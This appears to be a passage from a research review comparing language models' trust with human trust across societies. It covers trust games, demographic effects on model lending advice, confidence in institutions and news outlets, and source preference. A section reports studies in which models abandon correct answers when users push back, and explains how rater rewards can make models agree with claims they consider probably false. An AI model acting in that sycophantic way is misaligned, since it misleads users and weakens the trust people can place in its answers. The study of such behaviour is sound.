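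Yan and colleagues ran this procedure on 20 models between November 2025 and January 2026. For each model, they ran 270 chains, 30 from each of nine starting ratios from 0.1 to 0.9. Every chain lasted 30 rounds, and the answers usually settled within 20. The models included members of the GPT-4 and GPT-5 families, Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok-4.1-Fast, and open models from Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot.

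GPT-4.1's distribution came closest to the human one, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.130, where zero means two distributions are identical and higher values mean they differ more. GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1-Fast expected lower returns than people make on average. The distributions for Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct each had two peaks, as if the models expected two kinds of receiver. Closeness to the human distribution had no significant correlation with two measures of general ability, users' ratings of the models and skill at following instructions. Models that gave riskier answers on a safety test tended to be closer to the human distribution (r = −0.58, p = 0.039), but this was one of three correlations tested, so the p-value is not strong evidence.

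An expectation slightly below the human mean would matter a great deal to a sender who calculates, because sending is profitable only if the receiver returns more than one third of what they receive. GPT-5.2's low expectations may be unrelated to GPT-5 Nano's near-zero trust index, since these are different models. A proper comparison would need models tested in both studies, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

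### A forecast of people or a trait of the model?

Yan and colleagues tell the model to imagine that it is a behavioural economist, show it what earlier receivers returned, and ask what fraction "he/she will return to the player A". The answer is a forecast of how a person will behave in an experiment, so it comes close to measuring generalized trust. They describe their results as the trustworthiness of the models, but the answers don't show whether a model would return money itself.

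The researchers tested whether GPT-4.1's play matches the prior they had elicited from it. They showed it one past exchange, had it play the receiver, and checked how well different priors predicted what it returned. The root-mean-square error was 0.119 for the elicited prior, 0.127 for the human prior, and 0.161 for a uniform prior, under which every return ratio is equally likely. GPT-4.1 therefore returns roughly what it expects others to return. But its own prior predicts its returns only slightly better than the human prior does, and even the uniform prior's predictions correlate with them at 0.79, so most of its behaviour seems to follow the example it had just seen.

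The forecast could also come from published articles, which report that receivers return a little over a third. A model told to think like an economist may well use that figure. A close match to the human average would then show that the model recalls the trust-game literature well. Such a forecast would still be accurate, as calibrated trust requires, but it wouldn't be evidence of a disposition towards strangers that would appear in other situations.

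The match in spread is harder to interpret than the match in averages. Under the theorem behind the method, the chain's answers reproduce the prior if each answer is a random draw from the updated belief. If the model instead reports the average of that belief, which is how Yan and colleagues describe the task, the chain still has the correct mean but too little spread. With the prior in the example above, the standard deviation of the answers would be about 0.08 instead of 0.114. A model with the same prior as people could therefore look more certain than they are.

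### Which people the models resemble

The human standard deviation of 0.114 appears to describe how average results differ between experiments, not how individual receivers differ, because Johnson and Mislin pooled the averages of many experiments. Individuals differ far more. In Berg and colleagues' original experiment, fewer than half of the receivers gave back more than the sender had passed. A forecaster with an accurate picture of individual receivers might well expect two groups, one that keeps most of the money and another that shares it. The two-peaked distributions of Qwen and Llama count as unlike humans in this comparison, but they could be closer to real people than GPT-4.1's single peak.

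The comparison is also mismatched, because the models predicted returns while the human figures show what receivers actually returned. People's forecasts can be badly wrong, as the lost-wallet experiments showed. A model that shared human expectations would make the same mistakes, so it might score worse on this comparison than one that had learned the results. To find out whether a model trusts as people do, researchers would have to compare its predictions with people's predictions.

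Mannekote and colleagues instead checked whether a model's predictions rise and fall with human behaviour. They found that Llama 3.1 70B's predictions correlated highly with what people did at each of three stakes: $10, $44 and $100. But a correlation tests only the order of the predictions, so a model that predicted twice the right amount for everyone would have a perfect score.

These studies use different standards for "human-like" behavior. Xie and colleagues compare models with the players in a few earlier experiments, and Ou and colleagues compare them with 82 women. Yan and colleagues and Affonso use pooled averages, which come mostly from North America and Europe. Li and colleagues and Buyl and colleagues ran no human players. The pooled averages are also a lenient standard. If average return ratios follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution, about two thirds of the experiments had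 a ratio between 0.26 and 0.49. A model that predicted 0.30 would look pessimistic compared with the overall mean, but it could be exactly right about receivers in a particular country.

A search in December 2026 found no trust-game study that compares models with people in several societies, though one may exist. The published results therefore can't show whether GPT-4.1's predictions of how much a partner will return match those of Swedes, Americans or Kenyans. Johnson and Mislin's data are hard to use for this comparison because differences in procedure explain so much of the variation between experiments. Researchers would need to use one set of rules in every country, ask the players how much they expect back, and ask the models the same question.

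## How a model's trust changes with who the other person is

A model could match a country's average level of trust and still differ from its people in whom it trusts. Suppose the people of some country send every stranger about $5 in the trust game. A model that sends $8 to some partners and $2 to others could have the same average. *Economic and evolutionary hypotheses for cross-population variation in parochialism* (Hruschka and Henrich, 2013) reports that human populations differ reliably in how far people favour family, friends and community members over outsiders.

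### How people treat compatriots and foreigners

*Parochial trust and cooperation across 17 societies* (2017) reports an experiment in which people in 17 countries played the trust game as both senders and receivers. Their partners were compatriots, foreigners or people of unknown nationality. Players trusted and cooperated with compatriots more than with foreigners, and men favoured compatriots more than women did. Having their reputation at stake made people in every country more trusting and cooperative. The study found no evidence that material security, religiosity or exposure to disease explained why favouritism was stronger in some countries.

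*National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world* (Romano, Sutter and colleagues, 2021), a larger study, suggests that there may be little variation in favouritism to explain. It used prisoner's dilemmas with partners of different nationalities. People generally favoured their own nation, and the extent of this favouritism varied little between countries that differed in wealth or political stability. How much people gave to partners in general did vary.

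These results are compatible with Hruschka and Henrich, who compared relatives and neighbours with outsiders rather than compatriots with foreigners. Ross and Pisor, in *Perceived inequality and variability in the expression of parochial altruism*, add that favouring one's own group isn't universal and depends on local relations between groups. Given these results, a model that favoured compatriots would resemble people in most countries, so its treatment of relatives and neighbours might be a better guide to which society it resembles.

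To test a model for favouritism, experimenters have to assign it to a group, or describe the other person and see whether its answer changes.

### Borrowers, guides and babysitters

*A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans* (Lerman and Dover, 2025) used the second approach in five scenarios. In one, the model rated an employee's trust in a senior manager. In the other four, it advised a user on how much to lend a friend starting a business, how much to donate to a friend's nonprofit, how many days to travel with a guide, and how many hours to leave a child with a babysitter.

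Each description presented the person as high or low in each of three components of trustworthiness: competence, benevolence (concern for others) and integrity. It also gave the person's gender, age (20, 40 or 60) and religion (Christian, Jewish or Muslim). Each of five models judged all 144 combinations 12 times in every scenario, for a total of 43,200 runs. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-4o mini and o3-mini, and a Pro and a Flash model from Google's Gemini series. The Gemini versions ranged from 1.5 to 2.5 and differed between scenarios. All these models are now at least a generation old.

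After deciding, the model rated the person's competence, benevolence and integrity on a questionnaire. Lerman and Dover then used regressions to estimate how much each rating and each demographic detail changed the decision when the others stayed the same.

About 1,000 people from Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants, did the same tasks, roughly 200 per scenario. Lerman and Dover don't say which countries they lived in, so the comparison can show that models differ from this group, but not whether models resemble Americans, Indians or people from any other country.

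Models and people responded to a borrower's traits in broadly similar ways. For each extra point of competence, on a scale from 1 to 5, GPT-5 lent $16,524 more and the average person lent $4,148 more. For each extra point of integrity, GPT-5 lent $9,902 more and the average person $8,910 more. Benevolence slightly reduced GPT-5's loans and reduced people's loans by more, perhaps because kindness doesn't help a business repay its debts.

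People also tended to see the manager as good or bad overall. Their ratings of benevolence and integrity had a correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.34 for GPT-5. The regression explained 54% of the variation in GPT-5's loans but only 4% of the variation in people's. Lerman and Dover conclude that models apply a more rigid version of human trust. Some of that rigidity comes from the study's design, because what counts as a normal loan probably varies much less across 1,728 runs of one model than across 200 people.

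The loan scenario produced the largest demographic effects. In the table, "n.s." marks estimates that are not statistically distinguishable from zero.

| Change in loan ($) | GPT-5 | GPT-4o mini | o3-mini | Gemini 2 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man, not woman | +5,415 | +2,676 | +7,302 | +1,912 | +7,684 | −4,270 (n.s.) |
| Aged 60, not 20 | +23,155 | +16,626 | +34,683 | +10,788 | +14,517 | −4,174 (n.s.) |
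| Muslim, not Christian | −6,156 | −4,955 | −554 (n.s.) | −275 (n.s.) | +925 (n.s.) | +3,746 (n.s.) |
| Jewish, not Christian | +3,017 (n.s.) | +1,749 | +13,860 | +2,619 | +13,094 | +4,518 (n.s.) |

Age mattered most. For GPT-4o mini, being 60 instead of 20 had a larger effect than having the high-competence description instead of the low-competence one, which added about $12,800. For GPT-5, age had a little over half as much effect as competence, which added about $40,000.

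Lerman and Dover conclude that demographic effects are stronger and more systematic in models than in people. The loan scenario provides good evidence of this for age, since every model strongly favoured older borrowers while people, if anything, favoured younger ones. The evidence is weaker for gender, because people's estimated preference for lending to women was about as large as the models' average preference for men, though the sample of 200 was too small to tell whether people's preference was real. In the donation scenario, the estimated effects of gender and age were larger in people than in most models, but again the effects in people were not statistically significant. People may therefore have had biases that the study couldn't detect.

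The other scenarios gave smaller or less consistent effects:

- **Donations:** Every model gave more to a 60-year-old founder than to a 20-year-old, from $96 more for Gemini 2 Flash to $1,684 more for o3-mini. GPT-5 gave Muslim founders $113 more than Christian ones, although it had lent Muslims less.
- **Guide:** Three models recommended fewer days with a male guide. The difference was a little over one day for two of them and almost 12 days for Gemini 2 Flash. The user in this scenario is a young woman travelling to remote places, so the models may have been considering her safety more than the honesty of men in general.
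- **Babysitter:** No demographic detail changed any model's advice by more than about 13 minutes.
- **Manager:** Only GPT-4o mini showed detectable demographic effects, and they were below 0.06 points on a five-point scale.

The large effects all concern money, but the borrower and the founder are also the user's friends, while the guide and the babysitter are strangers from an advertisement. The study therefore can't separate the effect of money from the effect of friendship. It would be odd, though, if demographic details affected a model's trust more when the user already knew the person.

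### Warmth and competence in the trust game

Yan and colleagues used a repeated-prediction method to estimate what models expect receivers to return. They also varied the sender, though only with GPT-4.1, using senders such as a doctor, an AI, Elon Musk and Malala Yousafzai. The model's average predicted return ratio ranged from 0.298 to 0.447 across senders.

To explain the differences, they used a theory from social psychology that people judge others mainly on warmth (their intentions) and competence (their ability). They described four invented senders who were high or low on each, and fitted this equation to GPT-4.1's predictions:

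return ratio = 0.184 + 0.161W + 0.017C + 0.086WC

A sender low in both warmth and competence gets back 18% of the tripled money. High competence alone raises that only to 20%, while high warmth alone raises it to 35%. A sender high in both gets back 45%.

GPT-4.1 then rated the real people and occupations from 0 to 1 on both qualities. It gave Musk 0.40 for warmth and 0.99 for competence, and Mahatma Gandhi 0.95 and 0.90. Putting those ratings into the equation gives return ratios of about 0.30 for Musk and 0.43 for Gandhi. If each sent $10, Musk would get back about $9 and Gandhi almost $13. Across all the senders, the equation explained 81% of the variation in GPT-4.1's predictions.

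GPT-4.1 supplied both the ratings and the predictions, so that figure shows that the model is consistent, not that it is right about people. Yan and colleagues treat the model as a stand-in for the public without asking the public directly. The predictions also concern only how well others would treat Musk or Gandhi as senders, not whether either would keep a promise, so the experiment measures something narrower than trust in them.

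Competence mattered much more in Lerman and Dover's loan task, probably because an incompetent borrower may be unable to repay a loan, while anyone can hand back money they have just received.

### Giving a model a group of its own

*Uncovering Name-Based Biases in Large Language Models Through Simulated Trust Game* (Wei, Carvalho and Stamper, 2024) tested the effect of ethnicity on three small models, Llama 2 13B, Mistral 7B and Phi-2. The models predicted how much money a White man or an Asian woman would send to someone whose surname suggested one of five American racial groups. The receiver's apparent race affected the predictions of every model, including versions of Llama and Mistral trained to follow instructions. But the models were forecasting what an American investor would do, so a biased forecast might accurately describe biased people. Individual surnames also affected the predictions.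 In a sample of Phi-2's predictions for White men sending money to Black women, the amount ranged from $4.36 to $5.13 depending only on the names.

Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, made the model itself a group member, using 15 OpenAI models and three from Anthropic. Agents belonged to groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold, and divided ten points between a member of their own group and a member of the other. Chen measured favouritism as the difference between the two amounts. When the agents couldn't keep any points, the group label alone produced a median gap of about 6 points among the 12 OpenAI models that showed a clear effect. The gap fell to about 2 when agents could keep points.

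The agents' choices depended more on how they had seen others behave than on the group label. Chen gave them invented records of ten earlier rounds. If everyone in the record had shared equally, favouritism almost disappeared. If the agent's own group had favoured the other group, every model also favoured the other group. The newest models tested, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, split the points almost evenly by default. After a record in which each group favoured itself, Astra and Sonnet gave their own group about 6 points more than the other, while Opus gave its own group less than 1 point more.

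These three models show no favouritism by default, unlike the people in the 17-country experiment. The comparison is loose, because a team colour means much less than a nationality and Chen's agents were sharing points with no prospect of a return. Still, a model's favouritism seems to depend heavily on what the prompt contains, so a single figure for the gap would be weak evidence of which society the model resembles.

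A person's record can matter more to a model than their group. In Chen's experiment, the stronger models preferred a generous outsider to a stingy member of their own group. Kumar and colleagues found that a label can still matter when the record is the same. Their suspicious copy of Qwen3-32B had been trained on documents that portrayed users of AI assistants as exploitative. After ten generous exchanges, it sent $7.30 to a person described in general terms but about half as much to someone described as a user of AI assistants.

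Some simulations contain in-group trust only because their designers put it there. In Ling, Zheng and colleagues' *From Blueprint to Reality* (2026), simulated people trusted members of their own social class most throughout 25 rounds, but the designers had set that trust higher at the start.

No published study seems to have varied the nationality of a model's partner in the trust game and compared the resulting differences in trust with those found in people. *Identity and Institutions as Foundations of Ingroup Favoritism* provides suitable human data from an experiment with 3,236 people in 17 societies. The experiment measured trust, trustworthiness and expectations of a partner's trustworthiness when the partner was a compatriot, a foreigner or unidentified.

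### Whose stereotypes these are

*Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making* (Di, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of regional origin. It asked six models to choose between people who differed only in which of China's 34 provinces and regions they came from. One task was to choose whom to trust. Three of the models were Chinese (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.7-Plus and GLM-5.2) and three were American (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite).

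For every model, the most trusted region won at least 91 percentage points more of its comparisons than the least trusted one. Yet when the models rated regions on eight traits, their ratings of trustworthiness varied least. As with the standard trust question, the forced choice may exaggerate very slight preferences.

The Chinese and American models ranked regions similarly in the social tasks, which covered romance and cooperation as well as trust (average correlation 0.74). Richer regions tended to score higher (average correlation 0.72 between score and income), even though the models rated their people as slightly less warm. The developer's country therefore doesn't explain the rankings well. The American models may have learned Chinese regional stereotypes from text about China, or all six models may favour people from rich places. Di and colleagues didn't survey Chinese people, so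 their results can't show which explanation is right.

Overall, the evidence doesn't point to one society's stereotypes. The preference for older borrowers appears in all five models Lerman and Dover tested and could reflect a common association between age and experience. The preference for warm people fits a theory meant to describe people generally. The effects of religion are harder to explain by either one society's stereotypes or general human tendencies. The higher loans to Jewish borrowers resemble an old stereotype about Jews and money, but Gemini 2 Flash also recommended 15 more days with a Jewish guide than with a Christian one. GPT-5's treatment of Muslims changed direction between loans and donations, which is hard to reconcile with any fixed view of how far Muslims can be trusted.

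## How far models trust institutions and claims

Countries rank differently on confidence in institutions than on trust in strangers. Only 17% of Indians, for example, say most people can be trusted, but India came second only to Egypt in a 68-country survey of trust in scientists that Viktoria Cologna and colleagues published in 2025. Albania, however, came last for both trust in scientists and trust in strangers. Overall, trust in scientists was moderately high, averaging 3.6 on a scale from 1 to 5.

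Countries rank in yet another order on confidence in government. In the World Values Survey round that ended in 2022, more than nine in ten Chinese respondents expressed confidence in their government, compared with about a third of Americans. Some Chinese respondents may have been reluctant to criticize the government to an interviewer, but that alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

The Reuters Institute asks people in 47 countries whether they trust most news most of the time. In 2024, 69% said they did in Finland, compared with 23% in Greece and Hungary. In Nigeria, where only 13% trust most people, about six in ten trusted most news, although the institute surveys only English-speaking internet users there. Trust in news tends to be higher where the press is freer, according to *The Democratic Paradox in Large Language Models' Underestimation of Press Freedom* (2025). *Who Owns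 Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) found no relationship across 47 countries between trust in news and how concentrated media ownership is.

A model that expressed high trust in scientists and very low trust in strangers could resemble India in both respects. Researchers have to test a model's resemblance to a population separately for each kind of trust.

### What models predict about confidence in institutions

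The European Social Survey asks people to rate their trust in seven institutions from 0 to 10, including the police, the legal system and their country's parliament. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* had Qwen 2.5-7B answer as respondents from 30 countries. The model's national averages for trust in the police, parliament and the legal system correlated at about 0.80 with the real ones. The median correlation across all 42 questions in the study was 0.44.

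The model was much worse at estimating how high trust is. A simple average of neighbouring countries' survey results came closer to the true level on 41 of the 42 questions, including at least six of the seven about institutions. The study suggests that the model reproduces what people publicly say about a country. Journalists and academics write a lot about corrupt courts and respected police forces, which would help a model rank countries but not estimate whether the average Bulgarian would answer 3 or 5.

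Over all 42 questions, the model's average answers were too high in every country, by 0.36 scale points in Finland and by 1.40 in Bulgaria, the largest error. The questions cover many subjects, and on some of them a higher number is the less favourable answer, so the Bulgarian error doesn't mean that the model overestimated Bulgarians' trust in institutions by 1.40 points.

When the prompt gave only a range of numbers, the model often ranked countries backwards on questions where a low number meant "more". Naming the ends of the scale in words largely fixed this. This matters for measuring trust because the World Values Survey's confidence questions run from 1 for "a great deal" to 4 for "none at all", as the list in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) shows. A tester who left out those labels could wrongly conclude that a model ranks the most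 trusted governments as the least trusted.

Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models*, compared how accurately GPT-4o reproduced different countries' answers to the World Values Survey. They asked it 94 questions in 21 languages, telling it each time to answer as a citizen of a particular country. The questions covered 11 topics, including social capital and trust. GPT-4o did worst for Nigeria, Zimbabwe, Ethiopia and Tajikistan, whose languages have very few websites. But error rates were similar for languages with many websites and languages with few on every topic except security, ethical values, and political culture and regimes, so the trust questions probably didn't cause the poor results for these four countries.

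The definition of an error is also strictest for countries where people trust their institutions most. An answer counted as wrong if it missed the national average by at least half of that average. On the four-point confidence scale, lower scores mean more confidence, so a country with a lot of confidence in its government might average 1.6, and a miss of 0.8 would be an error. In a country that averaged 3.0, the model could miss by 1.4 and still pass.

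Newer models also seem to portray people as more positive about politics than they are. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) built 14,000 artificial respondents from the profiles of real people in 28 European countries. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini overstated how much influence people feel the political system allows them, by 0.38 and 0.47 standard deviations of the human answers, respectively. This feeling of influence plausibly goes together with trust in parliament, but the two aren't the same.

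The artificial respondents were also too typical of their groups. Across 15 attitude questions, a person's profile accounted for 19% of the variation in human answers, and it produced 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variation in the models' answers. If this holds for trust in institutions, a model simulating a group that mostly trusts the courts will leave out many of the members who don't.

All of these prompts described a person or named a country, so the answers don't show how much confidence a model expresses by default. Liu and colleagues collected default answers but averaged them over many subjects, so their averages don't show how much models trust institutions or strangers.

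Models can appear much less trusting when they rate institutions directly than when they predict what people say about them. *The Democratic Paradox* compared models' ratings of press freedom with the World Press Freedom Index. The models rated the press as less free than the index does, especially in the freest countries, and favored their own developers' countries. A model could thus overestimate how favorably Europeans speak of their institutions and still rate those institutions too harshly.

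### Which news outlets models find credible

Studies of news outlets rarely compare models with the public, and mostly use expert ratings or no human standard at all. For example, *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025) compares models' ratings of 2,302 outlets with those of NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check, two organizations that assess the reliability of news. Agreement with these organizations would show that a model is well informed, but not whose level of trust in the news it reflects.

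In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) showed screenshots of news articles to models that can read images, changing only the name at the top of the page. They asked the models whether this was a credible, trustworthy news source and recorded the log-odds of a yes. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over six articles on uncontroversial topics, with the log-odds converted into probabilities.

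| Name on the page | Log-odds of "yes" | Probability of "yes" (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | 6.32 | 99.8 |
| Reuters | 5.80 | 99.7 |
| The Guardian | 4.42 | 98.8 |
| BBC | 3.91 | 98.0 |
| Daily Mail | 1.48 | 81 |
| Daily Mirror | 1.06 | 74 |
| The Sun | −0.66 | 34 |
| National Enquirer | −4.59 | 1 |

The model's ranking of the eight outlets is close to that of Media Bias/Fact Check, with a rank correlation of 0.88, though with so few outlets the 95% interval runs from 0.26 to 1. The model's clearest mistake was to rate the Daily Mail above the Daily Mirror, which the experts rate higher.

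Liao and Cao also varied the quality of the article, giving some versions solid sourcing and others warning signs. The outlet's name affected the answer about 1.8 times as much as the quality did. They regard this as a failure to weigh the evidence, but their question was about the source, and a newspaper's record is a sensible guide to whether it is trustworthy. One weak article in the New York Times wouldn't make most readers call the paper unreliable. Asking whether the article's claims were true would have tested their conclusion better.

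Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, came closer to such a test. They gave twelve models pairs of articles with the same content but different outlet names, and asked which article met higher journalistic standards. Separately, they asked the models to rank the outlets directly. One set of outlets consisted of 20 each from the United States, Europe and China.

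The researchers calculated how often each model chose each outlet over the others. The standard deviation of these percentages measures how strongly a model favors some outlets over others. If a model ranked 60 outlets in a perfectly consistent order, the figure would be about 29. GPT-4.1-Mini, an OpenAI model from April 2025, scored 28.8 when ranking the outlets directly, so its order was almost perfectly consistent. When it judged articles, the figure fell to 14.3. A version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning scored 7.2 for outlets and 0.6 for articles, so the outlet's name made almost no difference to its choice of article. A model's stated ranking can therefore greatly exaggerate how much it relies on reputation when judging articles.

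Khan and colleagues also used real coverage of 3,855 events from AllSides, an American site that presents left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles side by side. Most of the models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets. When the researchers swapped the outlet names, the models' choices partly followed the names, so a right-leaning article was chosen more often when it carried a left-leaning outlet's name. Telling the models to ignore preconceptions about outlets had little effect.

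This pattern could resemble the views of Americans on the left, who trust mainstream outlets more than those on the right do, but it could equally reflect the outlets' professional reputations. The study didn't include people in the United States, Europe or China making the same choices, so it can't show whose view of the press the models reflect.

The developer's country seems to affect how models rate news in some evaluations. *Geopolitical Parallax* (2025) had Chinese and Western models score articles on politically sensitive subjects. The Chinese models gave higher scores for new information and description, while the Western models gave higher scores for subjectivity, fluency and presentation. Neither group simply trusted its own side's press.

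In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) had twelve much newer models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.7-Flash, search the web for products, hotels and academic papers. The researchers identified which websites each model favoured among results that met the same requirements, then looked at pairs in which one result met one requirement fewer. When the worse result came from a favoured site and the better one from a disfavoured site, the models picked the worse one a median of 68% of the time, counting only cases where they chose exactly one of the two. When the sites were reversed, they picked the worse result 2% of the time.

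Chinese and American models mostly favoured the same sites. All twelve preferred Walmart, including those from Alibaba and DeepSeek. The preference weakened when Song and colleagues hid the sites' names or supplied information missing from the results. This suggests that the models relied partly on a site's reputation when they lacked information, as a shopper might. But the experiment included no human shoppers for comparison, and relying on a shop to sell a suitable kettle is very different from believing what a newspaper reports.

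### What happens when sources disagree

Reputation is hard to separate from everything else a model has learned about a real newspaper. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, avoided this problem by inventing the sources and the facts. They gave 13 open models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families two tables that disagreed on one detail, such as a fictional person's date of birth, and had them choose which version was right. One table might come from a government agency and the other from a social media user.

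The measure of preference is the change in probability when the sources appear:

source preference = P(A with sources) − P(A without sources)

Suppose a model gives version A a probability of 50% when neither table has a source. If the figure rises to 70% when A comes from a government agency and B from a social media user, the model's preference for the agency is 20 percentage points. Subtracting the first probability removes any tendency to favour A for other reasons.

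Government agencies ranked first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. The split was again eleven to two when the models could also say that the question couldn't be answered. Most models seldom chose that option, even though nothing in the tables settled the question.

This order doesn't show that the models have much of the confidence in government that surveys measure. Schuster and colleagues matched each agency to the kind of fact it gave, so a civil registry, for example, gave details about a person. Someone who distrusts the government may still believe a civil registry about a date of birth. A disputed unemployment figure or a report on police misconduct would be a better test, because the government would have a reason to mislead.

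The preference for official sources was also easy to overturn. When two social media users gave the same version in separate tables, every model favored that version over the government agency's, and the preference moved by 34 points on average. It still moved by 30 points when the researchers repeated one user's table, but by only 6 when they listed both users above a single table. Most of the effect therefore came from repeating the text, and very little from adding a second source.

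People are also more likely to believe a statement they have heard before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. The models' behaviour resembles this effect, but Schuster and colleagues didn't run the experiment on people. They worked only in English, with American names and newspaper titles, and they expect that models might rank sources differently in other languages. An obvious next step would be to run the same task in China and the United States, because Chinese and American respondents differ greatly in their confidence in government.

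The models' stated preferences differed from their actual ones here too. The researchers asked 13 models directly which of two sources was more credible, for 15 kinds of comparison. In 139 of the 195 cases, the model stated the same preference it had shown when choosing between tables, but more strongly. In 38 cases, its stated preference was significantly in the opposite direction.

### When a model accepts what a user says

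Models often go along with claims that users make without evidence. In 2025 Aaron Fanous and colleagues tested versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on mathematical and medical questions, then disputed the answers. The models changed their answers in 58% of cases. They replaced a wrong answer with a right one in about 44% of all cases and a right answer with a wrong one in about 15%. Objections with an invented citation most often led to wrong answers, so the models responded to the appearance of evidence as well as to the user's disagreement.

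Researchers call excessive agreement with users sycophancy. Liao and Cao describe relying on a newspaper's name as closely related to sycophancy, since in both cases the model follows something other than the evidence. An important difference is that users and hired raters, unlike newspapers, rate the model's replies.

If raters give higher scores to replies that agree with them, training will make a model more agreeable even if it doesn't raise the probability the model assigns to users' claims. Suppose a reply gets 1 point for being correct and a bonus of b for agreeing with the user. If the user's claim has probability p of being true, agreeing scores p + b on average and disagreeing scores 1 − p, so agreeing scores higher whenever p is greater than (1 − b)/2. A bonus of 0.6 lowers this threshold from 50% to 20%. A model trained with that bonus could look very trusting while agreeing with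 many claims it rates as probably false.

Changing who makes the claim would help separate trust from agreement. A tester could invent a museum and give the model two equally plausible opening dates, 1928 and 1931, with no evidence for either. In one version, the user says, "I think it opened in 1931." In another, the user has no opinion but says a neighbour thinks it opened in 1931. In a third, the neighbour thinks it opened in 1931 and the user thinks it opened in 1928. The tester would also swap the dates so that the model's preference for one date couldn't affect the result.

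Suppose the model chooses 1931 half the time when nobody has expressed a view, 60% of the time when only the neighbour has, and 85% when the user has. The first 10 points of the increase would reflect trust in anyone's word, and the other 25 would depend on the claim being the user's own. If the model then sided with the user in nearly every disagreement with the neighbour, a tendency to agree with the user would explain the results better than a general trust in what people say.

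Even the extra 25 points might include some trust, because a person who asks about a museum may know more about it than their neighbour. To check, the tester could show the conversation to a fresh copy of the model, describe the user as a stranger, and ask how likely each date is to be correct. The copy would then not be judging a claim made by the person it is answering. If it gave the stranger's date a probability of about 60%, compared with the first copy's 85%, the extra 25 points would mostly be deference.

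The same test would work on people, who also agree with others out of politeness. Running it in several countries would show how readily people in each country accept an unsupported claim, and how much more readily they accept it when it comes from the person they are talking to.

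## Where a model's level of trust comes from

A model may seem to believe people readily for several reasons, each of which leads to different predictions. It may have learned from trusting writers, or from raters who gave agreeable replies high scores. Its developer may have written a rule requiring it to assume good faith. Or it may only look trusting because of how a researcher worded the question.

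| Possible source | What one would expect to see | What should change the level |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | The level is present before post-training, and models trained on similar text agree, whoever built them | A different mix of writers |
| People who write or rate replies in post-training | The finished assistant differs from the model it started as | Different raters with the same text |
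| The developer's written rules | Levels differ between developers and jump when a developer rewrites the rules, especially towards users | A new rule |
| The test | One model shows different levels under different wordings, answer orders or languages | A new questionnaire for the same model |

Several of these sources could affect the same model. A population can pass on its trust directly only through the text its members write or the replies they write and rate.

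### Who writes the text

Tao and colleagues point out that OpenAI has disclosed little about its training data since GPT-3. OpenAI did state in its GPT-4 technical report that most of the pretraining data was in English. Much of the text that models learn from comes from the web, so the languages of websites give a rough idea of the mix of languages in training data. For each language, the table shows the shares of websites and speakers that Kazemi and colleagues used in 2024, and the share of people in one country who say that most people can be trusted.

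| Language (country) | Share of websites (%) | Native speakers, share of world population (%) | Trust in that country (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English (United States) | 49.7 | 4.7 | 37 |
| Japanese (Japan) | 4.5 | 1.5 | 34 |
| Portuguese (Brazil) | 3.7 | 3.2 | 7 |
| Turkish (Turkey) | 1.8 | 1.0 | 14 |
| Mandarin (China) | 1.2 | 11.6 | 63 |
| Indonesian (Indonesia) | 1.2 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Greek (Greece) | 0.5 | 0.2 | 8 |
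| Hindi (India) | 0.04 | 4.3 | 17 |

English's share of websites is about ten times its share of native speakers, while Hindi's is about a hundredth. If text in each language carried the level of trust shown beside it, the average for these eight countries would be 34% weighted by websites and 40% weighted by native speakers. The dominance of English would then make a model slightly less trusting. But that result depends on China's doubtful 63%. Without China, the averages are 33% by websites and 22% by speakers, so the dominance of English would make the model more trusting. Either way, the model would be far less trusting than Denmark, which is at 74%.

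English text also comes from many countries besides the United States. Kazemi and colleagues found that GPT-4o represented Kenya and India better than the small number of Swahili and Hindi websites would predict. They suspect that English text from those countries is the reason.

Even within one country, the people who write most of the online text aren't representative of the population. They differ from it in age, class and gender, which may all be associated with different values. Education probably matters too. More educated people in France are much more likely to trust others, so if they also write more, the people behind most French text could be more trusting than the French population as a whole. Where governments censor the internet, what people write online may differ from what they would tell an interviewer in private.

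Developers then select from this text. Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, is not a representative sample of the web, and one popular method of filtering it relies on which pages Reddit users voted for. Chinese text has further gaps, because WeChat and Douyin, two of China's largest platforms, don't share their data with outside developers. Kazemi and colleagues cite a report by the journalist Zeyi Yang that many of the Chinese word fragments in GPT-4o's vocabulary came from spam, pornography and gambling sites. A model would learn very little from such pages about how Chinese people regard strangers.

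### What the text says about people

What people write about trust may not match what they would tell a pollster. Newspapers report frauds but not the millions of honest purchases. Advice columns warn readers about strangers who ask for bank details, and many novels depend on a betrayal. A Dane who trusts almost everyone may still write online mainly about the one tradesman who took a deposit and disappeared. A model trained on Danish text could therefore learn a less trusting view of people than Danes hold.

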